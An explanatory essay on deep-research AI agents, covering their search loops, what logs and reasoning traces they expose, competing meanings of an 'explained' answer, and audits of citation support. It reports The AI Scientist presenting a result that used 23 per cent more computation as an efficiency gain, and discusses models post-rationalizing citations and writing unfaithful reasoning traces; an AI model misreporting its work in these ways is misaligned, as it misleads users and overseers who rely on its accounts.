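# Deep-research AI agents and their explanations: what "explainable" can and cannot mean

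## How a deep-research agent reaches an answer, and what it leaves to inspect

A deep-research agent is an AI system that answers an open question by searching for material over many steps, reading what it finds and writing an answer with citations. The best-known example is Deep Research in ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in February 2025. A user might ask it about the economic effects of a new drug and, some minutes later, get a long report whose sentences link to web pages. These links and the progress notes the product displays make the report look like an explained answer. Whether it is one depends on how the system produced the text and how much of that process anyone can check afterwards.

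A deep-research agent is built around a language model, a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that can therefore write answers, plans and search queries. Training leaves a great deal of information in the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers call this information parametric memory, and a model can answer many questions from it without looking anything up. With retrieval, a search system picks documents out of a collection, such as the web or Wikipedia, and adds their text to the model's input. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training search agents, contrasts conventional language models, which respond mainly from parametric memory, with research agents, which keep going back to outside sources and revising their assumptions. An agent that retrieves documents can still draw on its parametric memory,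 so a reader cannot tell from a citation alone which of the two a sentence came from.

The simplest way to combine a model with a search engine is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches once and then writes. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes research agents from these older systems by their flexible workflow. The older systems follow a fixed sequence, whereas an agent chooses each action based on the last result and may continue for dozens of steps.

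### From browsing models to research products

In December 2021, OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that typed queries into a text-only browser, followed links and collected passages to cite. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), a method in which a language model writes a short thought before each action and reads the result before its next thought. *EigentSearch-Q+* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as a typical design for open research agents, alongside fixed planning workflows.

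ChatGPT's Deep Research first ran on a version of o3, a model OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. A lighter version on o4-mini followed in April 2025, and the product moved to GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported that users could now restrict a search to particular websites, follow its progress live and interrupt it with questions. OpenAI also sold the older research models to outside developers, and its *Deprecation notice* lists both for shutdown in 2026. The product itself continues, and OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a tutorial last updated in September 2026, recommends it for topics where the relevant information is scattered over many sources. *SearchArt* lists Gemini Deep Research, Claude Research, Kimi-Researcher and Perplexity Deep Research among its commercial rivals, and Zhang and colleagues add Grok DeepSearch.

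Much of the technical documentation concerns the o3 generation, and findings about one generation do not automatically apply to the next.

### The search loop

Deep-research products differ in their details but share a few operations, which Shi and colleagues group into query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent further, to a model that can search the web, fetch a page or stop.

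An agent first splits the question into sub-questions, using what Shi and colleagues call parallel, sequential or tree-based planning. In parallel planning, it writes all the sub-questions at once and runs them side by side, which is fast, but no sub-question can use the answer to another. In sequential planning, it writes each sub-question based on what the last search returned. In tree-based planning, it opens several lines of search, pursues the promising ones and abandons the rest. ChatGPT adds two steps before planning. OpenAI's *deep research* guide for developers, which covers the o3 generation, describes an intermediate model that asks the user about goals and constraints, then rewrites the request as a longer, more detailed prompt, so the research model starts from a text the user did not write.

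The agent writes a search query for each sub-question. The search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, URL and short snippet, and the agent chooses which pages to fetch in full. It may instead work from the snippets alone, which Yu and colleagues count among the typical failures.

Fetched pages can be very long, and a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window), so agents extract the relevant parts and keep notes. Zhang and colleagues made this process more visible by adding tools to the browsing agent of Eigent, an open-source system, that make the model write down its intermediate decisions. One tool proposes further queries, and another picks which pending query to run next. A third extracts the relevant details from a long page, and a fourth judges whether the evidence is sufficient. The system also keeps a list of the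 queries it has already run and blocks repeats. Average accuracy over four sets of questions rose by 3.0 percentage points with GPT-4.1 and 3.8 with GPT-5.1, but by only 0.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. With these additions, the agent used about 1.4 times as many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

Then the agent has to decide whether to search again. Yu and colleagues describe some agents that stop before they have the evidence they need and others that repeatedly pursue marginal leads. The model doesn't always make this decision itself. OpenAI lets developers cap the number of tool calls in a run, and other systems have their own limits. Readers may not be able to tell from a report whether the agent stopped searching because it had enough evidence or because it reached a limit.

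Last comes the report. Yu and colleagues write this step as

$$r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D})$$

where the model, with weights $\theta$, turns the question $q$ and the pool of collected documents $\mathcal{D}$ into a report $r$. Parametric memory sits in $\theta$. If $\mathcal{D}$ has a gap, the model can fill it from there, and Yu and colleagues describe this as common where the required structure of a report calls for something that the search did not turn up.

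### One agent or a team

In the ReAct pattern a single model does all of this, alternating between thinking and acting. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentIR*, write the trajectory, meaning the full sequence of one run, as

$$\mathcal{H}_T = (\tau_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, \tau_T, a_T)$$

At turn $t$, the model writes reasoning $\tau_t$ and an action $a_t$, both conditioned on everything before them, and the search system returns an observation $o_t$. The last action is the answer, so no observation follows it. These sequences can be long. Chen and colleagues tested agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that require many searches, and found that they averaged between 24 and 42 searches per question, depending on the agent and the search engine.

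One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows how parametric memory gets into a search. The task was to identify an artist from a country that joined the EU in 1995. The artist had won a certain award and had produced a well-known work in the backroom of a small studio, in a subgenre with a "euphoric finale". At its eighth turn the agent searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". Its reasoning just before that query shows that it had learned from earlier results that the award was a Grammy. It had also correctly guessed that the subgenre was progressive house and that the country was Sweden, Finland or Austria, and they attribute both guesses to parametric memory. The query included none of this, and a conventional search engine matched it to pages about video-game studios.

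Other systems divide the work among several agents, often the same language model under different instructions. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes one such system. An orchestrator, which directs the other agents, draws up a plan and a list of tasks, each with a search query and a note on what to look for. Reader agents go through the retrieved documents in parallel batches and extract snippets. An aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a mini-report, and can drop duplicates and weak evidence and point out conflicts. The orchestrator then checks what is still missing and either issues new tasks or requests the report. A separate writer agent composes the report from the mini-reports, whereas in many designs the orchestrator assembles it.

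The system passes citations down this chain as tags. It computes an identifier from each document's web address, the readers attach it to their snippets, the aggregator preserves it when merging them, and the writer turns the surviving identifiers into a bibliography. A reader of the report can therefore always get back to a document, but the sentence may no longer match it, because three agents in succession have handled the content and the last worked from mini-reports. A team of agents also has no single line of reasoning to read from beginning to end. Each agent has its own instructions and input, and an explanation of the report has to combine them.

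### The sixth governor of Hawaii

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes a run short enough to follow in full. The agent is far smaller than a commercial product. It uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, and searches Wikipedia up to four times in the ReAct pattern. For each query, a keyword search ranks paragraphs, a second model reorders the top 50, and the agent gets the best ten, minus any it has already seen. Its instructions are to reason before each action, never repeat a query, answer with a short phrase, and cite document numbers or state that there are none. If it reaches the fourth search, it is to give its best guess.

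The agent had to find the political party of an unnamed politician, described as the sixth governor of Hawaii and as having passed bills to help with global warming. Its first search returned a passage that gave Linda Lingle's term as governor, 2002 to 2010, but had nothing about her party or environmental laws. The agent included her name in its next query, which retrieved a passage identifying her as a Republican.

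The first passage would be useless to someone who had only that passage and the question, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue that without it the agent would never have learned whose party to look up. Parallel planning would have struggled here because the model could not have written the second query before the first result came back, unless it already knew the governor's name from its training.

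Later in the same paper, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give a different account, in which the agent reads at step 1 that Lingle was the first Republican governor of Hawaii since 1962. The first search returned several passages, so another of them may have contained that fact. If so, the agent already knew Lingle's party before its second query and did not learn it from that query. The paper does not print the log of the run, so readers cannot check which account is right. Even for a two-step search, a coherent account can leave it unclear what the agent had read and when.

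### What remains after a run, and who can see it

A run can leave four kinds of material: the cited report, the reasoning trace, the execution log and the model's internal activations. The reasoning trace is the text the model wrote as its thinking before it acted or answered. The execution log is the system's record of the queries it sent, the pages that came back, the notes it passed on and the time of each step. The activations are the numbers the network computed to produce each word, and they are lost unless someone records them. For the Lingle question, the report is a phrase with document numbers, and the log holds the queries and the identifiers of the passages the agent saw.

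Access depends mostly on whether the model is closed, so that people can use it only through its developer's servers, or open-weight, so that anyone can download it and run it. For OpenAI's products and for open-weight models it looks like this:

| Material | User of ChatGPT | Developer using OpenAI's interface | Someone running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited report | Yes, with a list of sources | Yes | Yes |
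| Reasoning trace | A summary of the steps | A summary, on request | The full text |
| Execution log | An activity history | Searches, page visits and code runs | Whatever the system records |
| Internal activations | No | No | Yes, with suitable software |

ChatGPT now shows users more about a deep-research run than it did at first. When OpenAI launched deep research in 2025, a sidebar showed a summary of the steps taken and the sources used. OpenAI's help pages now describe a research plan that the user can edit before the run, and a finished report with a sources section and a history of the research.

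Developers who call the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API) get a more exact log. In the output that OpenAI documents for the o3-generation research models, each web action has its own entry, identified as a search, the opening of a page, or a search for words within a page. Runs of program code have entries too. Developers can also request the sources behind each search call, according to OpenAI's *websocket events* reference. The log is a solid basis for reconstructing where the agent went, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent read, because web pages change and a list of sources does not preserve their text.

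Reasoning is the least visible part of a closed model's work. OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* promises developers "all intermediate steps", including reasoning, but the reasoning entries contain only summaries. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, in a version that recommends GPT-5.5, says the company does not expose the raw reasoning text. Developers get a summary only if they opt in. The response also reports how many tokens the model spent on reasoning, which OpenAI bills for. Developers can obtain an encrypted copy of the reasoning, but only to pass it back to the model in a later turn.

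Even the reasoning summary can be missing. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply giving the company's internal position described these gaps in o3's output as known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request includes tools, which research agents always use. The same reply promised improvements, and OpenAI had already rolled out a better summary system for the GPT-5 models.

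A summary is also a separate text from the raw trace it describes. In the guide's example, the user asks for the capital of France. In the summary, the model considers adding a hint of the city's charm to its reply, but the reply is one plain sentence. Without the raw trace, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model dropped the idea or the summary overstated it.

OpenAI has justified this policy on grounds of safety, in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, and of competitive advantage, when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Willison took the second reason to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their models on its reasoning text. He called the loss of transparency a big step backwards for people who build on such models.

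By contrast, open-weight models, including OpenAI's own, make their full reasoning available. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives instructions for handling the full reasoning of its gpt-oss models, and notes that the company's hosted models will not offer it for the time being. The blog post *what is reasoning* explains that a gpt-oss model writes a marker, then its reasoning in ordinary words, then another marker and the answer, and that software sorts the two parts into separate streams. The post also guesses that closed models pass the reasoning through a simple summarising model.

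The full text of an agent's reasoning is useful to those who can get it. Chen and colleagues trained a search model to read the agent's reasoning along with each query. The open-weight agent Tongyi-DeepResearch answered 66 per cent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with this model, compared with 49 per cent using the same model before that training, when it saw only the query. Part of the gain comes from the training itself, but the reasoning evidently contains information about what the agent is looking for that its queries lack.

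Activations are the deepest layer of the record, and the fewest people can access them. Only the company that runs a closed model can record its activations. Anyone with the right equipment can record those of an open-weight model, but interpreting the numbers takes further methods. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran an open-weight model but still treated its underlying reasoning state as unobservable and not cleanly manipulable, and experimented instead on the documents the agent received.

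An explanation of an answer can use any of this material. It is plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the Qwen model could already identify Lingle as a Republican from its training, and would have done so whatever its second search returned. An explanation that it got her party from the second passage would then be plausible, and the passage would support the answer, but the explanation would not be faithful. Shi and colleagues use "faithfulness" in another sense, for how closely an answer keeps to the content the agent retrieved. An answer can be faithful in that sense whatever caused the model to give it.

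## Four things people mean by an explained answer

Like "faithfulness", the word "explained" means different things in different papers. Some researchers call an agent's answer explained if the sources cited in its report support it, and some if the reasoning written in its trace leads to it. Others reserve the word for an account of the process inside the model that caused the answer, and still others ask only for an execution log that lets someone check what the agent did. An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another, and defenders of each have serious reasons for finding the rest insufficient.

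### The sources support it

A reader who doubts a sentence in a report usually wants to know where it came from and whether the source supports it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can write a scientific-looking report in minutes, so the slow part is finding out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the evidence conflicts. The paper calls for every key claim to link to specific evidence, and for each link to record whether the source supports, contradicts or refines the claim.

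They express the requirement as a comparison of effort. A research agent is auditable, on their definition, if independent reviewers can verify its claims with

$$E_{\text{verify}} \ll E_{\text{generate}}$$

The reviewers may use only the agent's output, the cited sources and a provenance graph, which is a stored map of the links from sources through reasoning steps to claims. The agent fails if the reviewers have to rerun experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs, because an agent hasn't saved any work if checking its report takes about as much work as doing the research.

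Rasheed and colleagues do not quantify "much less", and the inequality also depends on whose effort the check is compared with. If it is the agent's few minutes, hardly any human check could pass. Their examples compare the check with an expert doing the research by hand, which is the more sensible reading.

Rasheed and colleagues' main example is The AI Scientist, a system that proposes, runs and writes up machine-learning experiments. One of its tasks was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23 per cent more computation, and the manuscript still presented the result as a gain in efficiency. The logs contained the code and the results, but not why the system counted higher accuracy as efficiency. The independent evaluators who noticed the contradiction needed hours with the code and logs to reconstruct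 what had happened. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that a log of actions is not enough, because it doesn't show how the system got from evidence to claim.

They propose four measures. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources. Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim:

$$P_{\text{Snd}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(c,s)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbf{1}[\nu(c,s) > \tau]$$

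Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs in which claim $c$ cites source $s$, $\nu$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how far the claim follows from the source, and $\tau$ is a threshold that can differ between fields. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts the report points out among its sources. Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

In a worked example, an agent has four sources on whether retrieval makes a model's long answers more accurate. In one version of its report, the agent claims that retrieval raises accuracy by 15 to 20 per cent, is the best choice for all factual tasks and helps models of every size. Only one of the four citations supports its claim, and the agent contradicts its own sources twice without saying so. In the other version, the agent links each claim to evidence from the same four sources and so reaches a narrower conclusion,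 that retrieval helps small models while large ones do about as well or better without it.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that readers need links from claims to sources even when a report is entirely correct, because someone relying on a synthesis of dozens of papers still has to see which ones support each claim. This is their reply to critics who expect larger models to make such measures unnecessary. They answer objections to the expense and delay of checking every claim during writing by arguing that a bad report costs more later.

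Rasheed and colleagues complain that nobody can reconstruct which passages influenced which claims. The measures do not capture this problem. Testing for soundness would not detect it, because a claim can follow from a passage that played no part in producing it. Many readers can do without this information. Someone who wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure can read the cited trial without knowing how the agent produced the sentence.

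### The stated reasoning leads to it

A list of sources doesn't show a reader why the agent looked for them. In the run about Hawaii's sixth governor, the second query contained a name that was not in the user's question. To find out where the name came from, a reader would naturally look at the text the agent wrote between its two searches. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) value reasoning traces because users can follow how the agent broke a complex question into simple queries and got from the results to an answer.

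Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give the fullest defence of written reasoning. They describe reasoning as a kind of search. A system starts from an input $x$ and moves through intermediate states,

$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \ldots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1})$$

choosing each step $f_t$ in light of the state before it, and it stops at the first state that meets a stopping condition $H(x, s_k) = 1$. Web search is one of their illustrations: the state is what the searcher knows so far, a step refines the query, and the process ends when the searcher has found the item. A correct final answer is weak evidence that any of this took place. The model may have reproduced a text it saw in training, or relied on a strong association between words. Either could yield "Republican" for the Hawaii question.

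One reason to have the steps in writing is that outsiders cannot record the activations of closed models, so they have to rely on what the model writes. Another reason comes from the theory of computation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it cannot compute for as long as a hard problem requires in a single pass. But it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue. Nwadike and colleagues report that, in an idealised setting, a transformer that writes $t(n)$ intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ can simulate any $t(n)$-step computation of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

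If this argument is right, the trace is part of the computation that produces the answer, so there is more reason to treat it as an explanation than an account written afterwards. But the argument applies only to hard problems. A model that already has the answer in parametric memory does not need the extra steps and may write them anyway. The mathematics also does not guarantee that the meaning a human reads in the text is what helps the model.

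People usually object to traces because they can be unfaithful. Researchers have found that models can leave out things that influenced them, and that answers can stay the same after someone cuts short or corrupts the reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues accept this but treat it as a problem to fix, "rather than a reason to abandon process-based evaluation". They think some of the tests are too strict, because they count a trace as unfaithful whenever it omits a cue that affected the answer, although an incomplete trace may still describe reasoning that mattered. They prefer to test a trace by changing a step on which the answer should depend and seeing whether the answer changes. Anyone who offers a trace as evidence should report the result of such a test, and developers can train models to depend more on what they write.

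Nwadike and colleagues also want each step to be valid, meaning that it is correct and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. A model may write out bad reasoning that it did rely on, which is faithful but not valid, or good reasoning that it did not use, which is valid but not faithful.

Their guide is for researchers who measure how well models reason, and these researchers can treat faithfulness as something to improve over time. But a trace that is probably unfaithful today is not much help to someone who already has a finished report, even if next year's traces will be better.

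### It names what caused the answer

A careful writer could meet both of these demands after reaching a conclusion, by finding good sources for it and composing a sound argument that leads to it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) think this would miss the purpose of a citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* cites a dictionary definition of "attribute" as to explain something by indicating its cause. It treats a model's citations as explanations the model gives of itself, which have to describe how it actually reached its answer.

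Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and the search returns one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. The citation is correct, but the model could very likely have answered without the search and may only have looked for a document that supported its answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. A reader can't detect it from the response, because a model that had taken the answer from the document would have produced the same sentence and citation. A model that matches words carelessly might also cite the nightlife document, but a reader can catch that mistake.

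The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is older than research agents. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg set it out for language models in 2020 and argued that human ratings should not serve as a measure of faithfulness, because people rating an explanation can judge only how convincing it is. A diligent reader with the documents open can judge very well whether the sources support an answer, but cannot find out from them what caused the agent to give it.

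Wallat and colleagues argue that even when a source supports a sentence, it matters whether the agent actually used that source. Citations invite readers to judge an answer by the credibility of its source, which only makes sense if the answer came from there. If a report cites a medicines regulator for a maximum dose, for example, the reader assumes that the agent has passed on the regulator's current figure. If the model instead reproduced the dose from some unknown text in its training data, and the regulator's page happened to agree, this does no harm this time, but the reader has no assurance that the agent would have reported the new figure if the regulator had lowered it last month. Wallat and colleagues single out law and medicine as fields where documents are too complicated for a quick fact check to be adequate, and they cite research in which explanations increased people's trust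 even when they were misleading.

This is the most demanding of the four senses, and some common designs cannot meet it. If a system writes its answer first and searches for citations afterwards, those citations cannot reflect how it reached the answer, even if they are accurate. Other designs could meet it, but Wallat and colleagues concede that there is no single test of whether they do.

### It records what the agent did

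Another response to the difficulty of looking inside a model is to avoid claims about its internals. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) explain a run using only its execution log, which they turn into a step-by-step report and a short plain-language account. Every positive statement in the step-by-step report must point to a log entry. They examine what the agent did, what information came back, and whether it proceeded as if part of the task were settled when the log contained no evidence for it, but they do not try to judge whether its final answer is correct.

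That last item could be very useful to a reader. If no search in the Hawaii run returned anything about the politician's bills on global warming, an account based on the log would show this, even though the answer "Republican" looks complete.

This approach is attractive because its claims are modest enough to be true. An operator can log an agent as easily when it runs on a closed model as on an open-weight one, and the same method works for agents of different designs. Vineis and colleagues also cite a warning that showing people a model's chain of thought can create an illusion of explainability. If the log includes the agent's written reasoning, they record it as the agent's output, separate from what the tools returned. For example, the log can show that the agent wrote "Lingle is a Republican" and, separately, that a passage identified her as one, but neither entry establishes what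 the model believed.

Some interpretation remains even here. Vineis and colleagues infer from an agent's next action whether it treats a requirement as settled, but an agent that moves on may have given up or reached its search limit. They also call an account "faithful" if it matches the log, regardless of what produced the answer.

In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey led from the Vector Institute in Toronto, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) argue from the needs of the people who need records. Users, they write, want to know why they got a result, how the agent arrived at it and what it means for them. Developers want to find faults, auditors want reproducible evidence, and regulators want proof that an operator met its obligations. An explanation written at the end can't provide all this, so designers have to decide before the run what the agent will record, and the system has to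 record it as it goes.

Raza and colleagues propose a standard bundle called the Minimal Explanation Packet, which contains a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and hashes of the evidence. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, which changes if the text does. It would show whether a web page had changed since the agent read it, but it could not restore the old page. The survey includes no tests of the packet. Raza and colleagues also go further than Vineis and colleagues by including among the aims of transparency that an explanation should reflect the system's actual computation.

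### Four verdicts on the Lingle answer

Suppose the agent's report answers the Hawaii question with "Republican" and cites only the passage that names Linda Lingle's party. The answer is right, since GDELT Cloud's profile page *Linda Lingle* lists her as Hawaii's sixth governor and a Republican. Suppose also that the operator kept a full log, and that the agent wrote before its second search that the governor was Lingle and that it still needed her party.

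| Sense of "explained" | What someone would examine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The sources support it | The cited passage | Partly. It supports her party, but may not show that she is the politician in the question |
| The stated reasoning leads to it | The reasoning trace | Yes, from the governor to her party, though nothing covers the bills on global warming |
| It names what caused the answer | Reruns without each passage | Unknown, and incomplete at best, because the passage with her name has no citation |
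| It records what the agent did | The execution log | Yes for the log, which has both searches in order. No for the report, which omits the first |

Whether a source supports a claim depends on how much the claim is taken to include. Wallat and colleagues distinguish the words that carry a citation from the underlying claim. Here the cited word is "Republican", and the claim is that the sixth governor of Hawaii, who passed certain bills, was a Republican. A reader who checks only that Lingle was a Republican will find the citation sufficient, but one who checks the whole claim will want at least one more source.

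The cause of the answer depends on what information the model had and when. If the answer came from the passages, it came from both, but the report cites only one. If the model supplied Lingle's party from its training, the report cites a passage that only matched what the model had already learned. In the second of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' two accounts of this run, the agent received the cited passage after it had its answer. A full log would show which passages the agent received and in what order, but not which of them it used.

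An agent that could have named Lingle's party without searching could meet the standards for source support and for its log but fail the one for cause. An agent that could not have named it might rely on a web page that wrongly calls her a Democrat. Its answer would then be wrong, even though the source supports it, the citation is faithful, and the trace may be sensible. None of the four senses guarantees a true answer, which is a good reason to judge explanation and accuracy separately.

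### Where the disagreement is about facts

A reader can ask for all four kinds of explanation at once. The dispute is partly about what the word "explained" means, which no experiment can settle. But the case for each kind also rests on assumptions about how agents behave, and researchers can test those.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that in many reports the sources do not support the claims, and that these reports look as scholarly as those whose sources do. Readers could trust the links and check only a few if nearly every citation held up, but if many do not, the links add to the work of checking because someone has to open every one.

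An explained answer can mean one whose cited sources caused its claims. Wallat and colleagues experimented with a model that searches once and then answers, and they believe that sources often support claims they did not cause. If they are right, readers can't treat support as a reliable sign of cause, and post-rationalization is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. A deep-research agent might do better, since people tend to ask it questions whose answers the model has not memorised, or worse, since it has many more documents from which to pick one that agrees with it.

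An explained answer can mean one that the written reasoning drives. The defence of traces requires this to be true often enough to matter, or at least to be achievable through training. An agent's reasoning can guide its searches, shape its final report, or do one without the other. It may determine the next query but have little influence on the report, particularly when another agent writes the report from notes.

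Rasheed and colleagues nearly contradict Vineis and colleagues on whether a log can stand in for reasoning, although the two groups have different logs in mind. The AI Scientist's logs held code and results, and the puzzling step was a judgement about what the results meant. In the Lingle run, a bare list of queries and passages explains a lot, because her name appears in the first set of results and then in the second query, and most people would infer that the agent got it from those results. A log is probably most useful when each step visibly affects the next search, and least useful when the agent weighs conflicting evidence and writes a conclusion. It also omits anything the model recalled from training without writing it down.

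The results of these tests can be hard to grade. A large evaluation of source support needs software to decide whether a claim follows from a passage, so the score depends on the software and its threshold. Tests of cause can be ambiguous. Wallat and colleagues plant the words of an answer in an unrelated document and see whether the model cites it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), which reproduces this test, objects that the document now does contain those words, so a model that cites it may simply be following an instruction to answer from the passages. Comparing an explanation with a log is also hard to automate. Vineis and colleagues did not trust a language model to check their step-by-step reports against long logs, so they had people reconstruct a sample of the runs by hand.

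## Whether the cited sources support the report

Citations are the easiest kind of explanation to test from outside, because a tester needs only the finished report and the pages it cites. This means researchers can audit even closed commercial products. Published failure rates range from about 3 per cent of citations to more than 80 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences in how studies count failures.

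### Turning a report into a score

A tester first splits the report into claims, usually one sentence at a time, and sets aside those that need no citation, such as an introduction or a remark like "That's a great question!" The tester then matches each claim to its citations and downloads the text of the cited pages. A person, or more often a language model called an LLM judge, reads each claim alongside that text and decides whether the text supports the claim. LLM judges make mistakes, but the earlier steps also affect the result.

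Two numbers summarise the outcome, and the second is what Rasheed and colleagues call provenance soundness:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims supported by the sources they cite}}{\text{claims that need a citation}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

A hypothetical report on a blood-pressure drug has 10 claims that need a citation and 12 citations. Six of the claims have nine citations in total, all of which support them. Two more claims have the other three citations, but the cited pages don't support them. The last two claims have no citation. Citation recall, the share of claims that are supported, is 6/10, or 0.6. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their claim, is 9/12, or 0.75.

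Either number is easy to raise without improving the report. If the agent deleted its three bad citations, precision would rise to 1.0, but four claims would still lack support and recall would stay at 0.6. If it attached every source to every claim, recall might rise, but precision would fall sharply.

Some claims need two sources. Suppose the report says that the drug works better than an older one and costs half as much, and cites a trial for the first part and a price list for the second. Under the definitions in *InsightRAG* (2026), the claim counts towards recall because the two sources together are sufficient, and both citations count towards precision because removing either would leave part of the claim unsupported. A cruder test that compares the sentence with one source at a time would fail the claim and both citations, because neither source supports the whole sentence.

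### DeepTRACE

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audits commercial products on eight measures, which are based on several of the 16 common failings that users identified in an earlier study. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

For each answer, they fill in two matrices with a row for every statement and a column for every source the system lists. In the citation matrix $C$, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support matrix $S$, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Their example has seven statements, one of them filler, and five sources. $C$ contains seven 1s and $S$ contains ten, and four cells are 1 in both.

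| Measure | Definition | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | An answer to a debate question lacks arguments for or arguments against | No (three for, two against) |
| Overconfident answer | A one-sided answer also gets the top score for confident wording | No |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that address the question | 6/7 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 0/5 |
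| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1/6 |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to cover all the supported statements | 3/5 |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 4/7 |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of all supporting links that the answer cites | 4/10 |

The last two come straight from the grids, where $\odot$ multiplies them cell by cell:

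$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum C} \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum S}$$

Citation accuracy is the same as citation precision. None of the eight measures is quite citation recall, because the count of unsupported statements compares each statement with every source on the list, not just the ones it cites. The sixth statement in the illustration counts as supported because a listed source supports it, but a reader who followed its link would find a different source that doesn't. It is also odd to want full thoroughness, since a sentence with five supporting sources loses marks for citing only the best one.

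The team put 303 questions to nine systems and reported the results as of 27 August 2025. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 questions, and the other 168 were debate questions from the website ProCon. Three of the systems were search engines that write answers (Perplexity, You.com and Bing), one was GPT-5 with ordinary web search, and five were deep-research or extended-thinking modes. GPT-5 judged whether the source supported the statement in some 80,000 statement-source pairs. On a sample of 100 pairs, its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which the team calls moderate agreement.

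| System | Citation accuracy (%) | Citation thoroughness (%) | Unsupported statements (%) | One-sided answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 54.7 |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3 | 83.5 | 74.6 | 63.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 13.2 | 90.2 | 94.8 |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0 | 9.1 | 97.5 | 63.1 |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3 | 27.1 | 53.6 | 80.1 |
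| GPT-5 web search | 31.4 | 17.9 | 58.9 | 69.7 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 40 to 80 per cent for citation accuracy. The low end seems to come from Gemini's score, which is 40.3 per cent in the paper's text but 50.3 per cent in its table, so one figure is probably a misprint.

GPT-5's deep-research mode did clearly better than the rest, but at the reported rates, roughly 15 of the about 142 statements in its average report would be relevant claims that no listed source supports. Long lists of sources did not help. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer but cited only a third of them.

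The figures in Perplexity's row are hard to reconcile. If 97.5 per cent of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source, 58 per cent of its citations can hardly have been accurate, unless most of the accurate ones were attached to sentences that the judge had classed as filler. Under the judge's instructions, however, sentences with citations are almost never filler. The ranking of the systems may still hold, but the individual percentages warrant some caution, and all of them describe products that have since changed.

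### Working links, relevant pages, unsupported facts

A citation can fail because the link is dead, the page is about something else, or the page is on the right topic but doesn't contain the cited fact. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested for each failure separately in *Cited but Not Verified*. The team, at the accounting firm PwC, ran 14 models as research agents with web search on questions drawn from a set of 130. The results therefore describe the models in PwC's own set-up, not the commercial research products.

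A program first checked whether each cited page loaded. An LLM judge then decided whether the page covered the same topic as the claim and, in a third test, whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. A citation failed the third test if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain.

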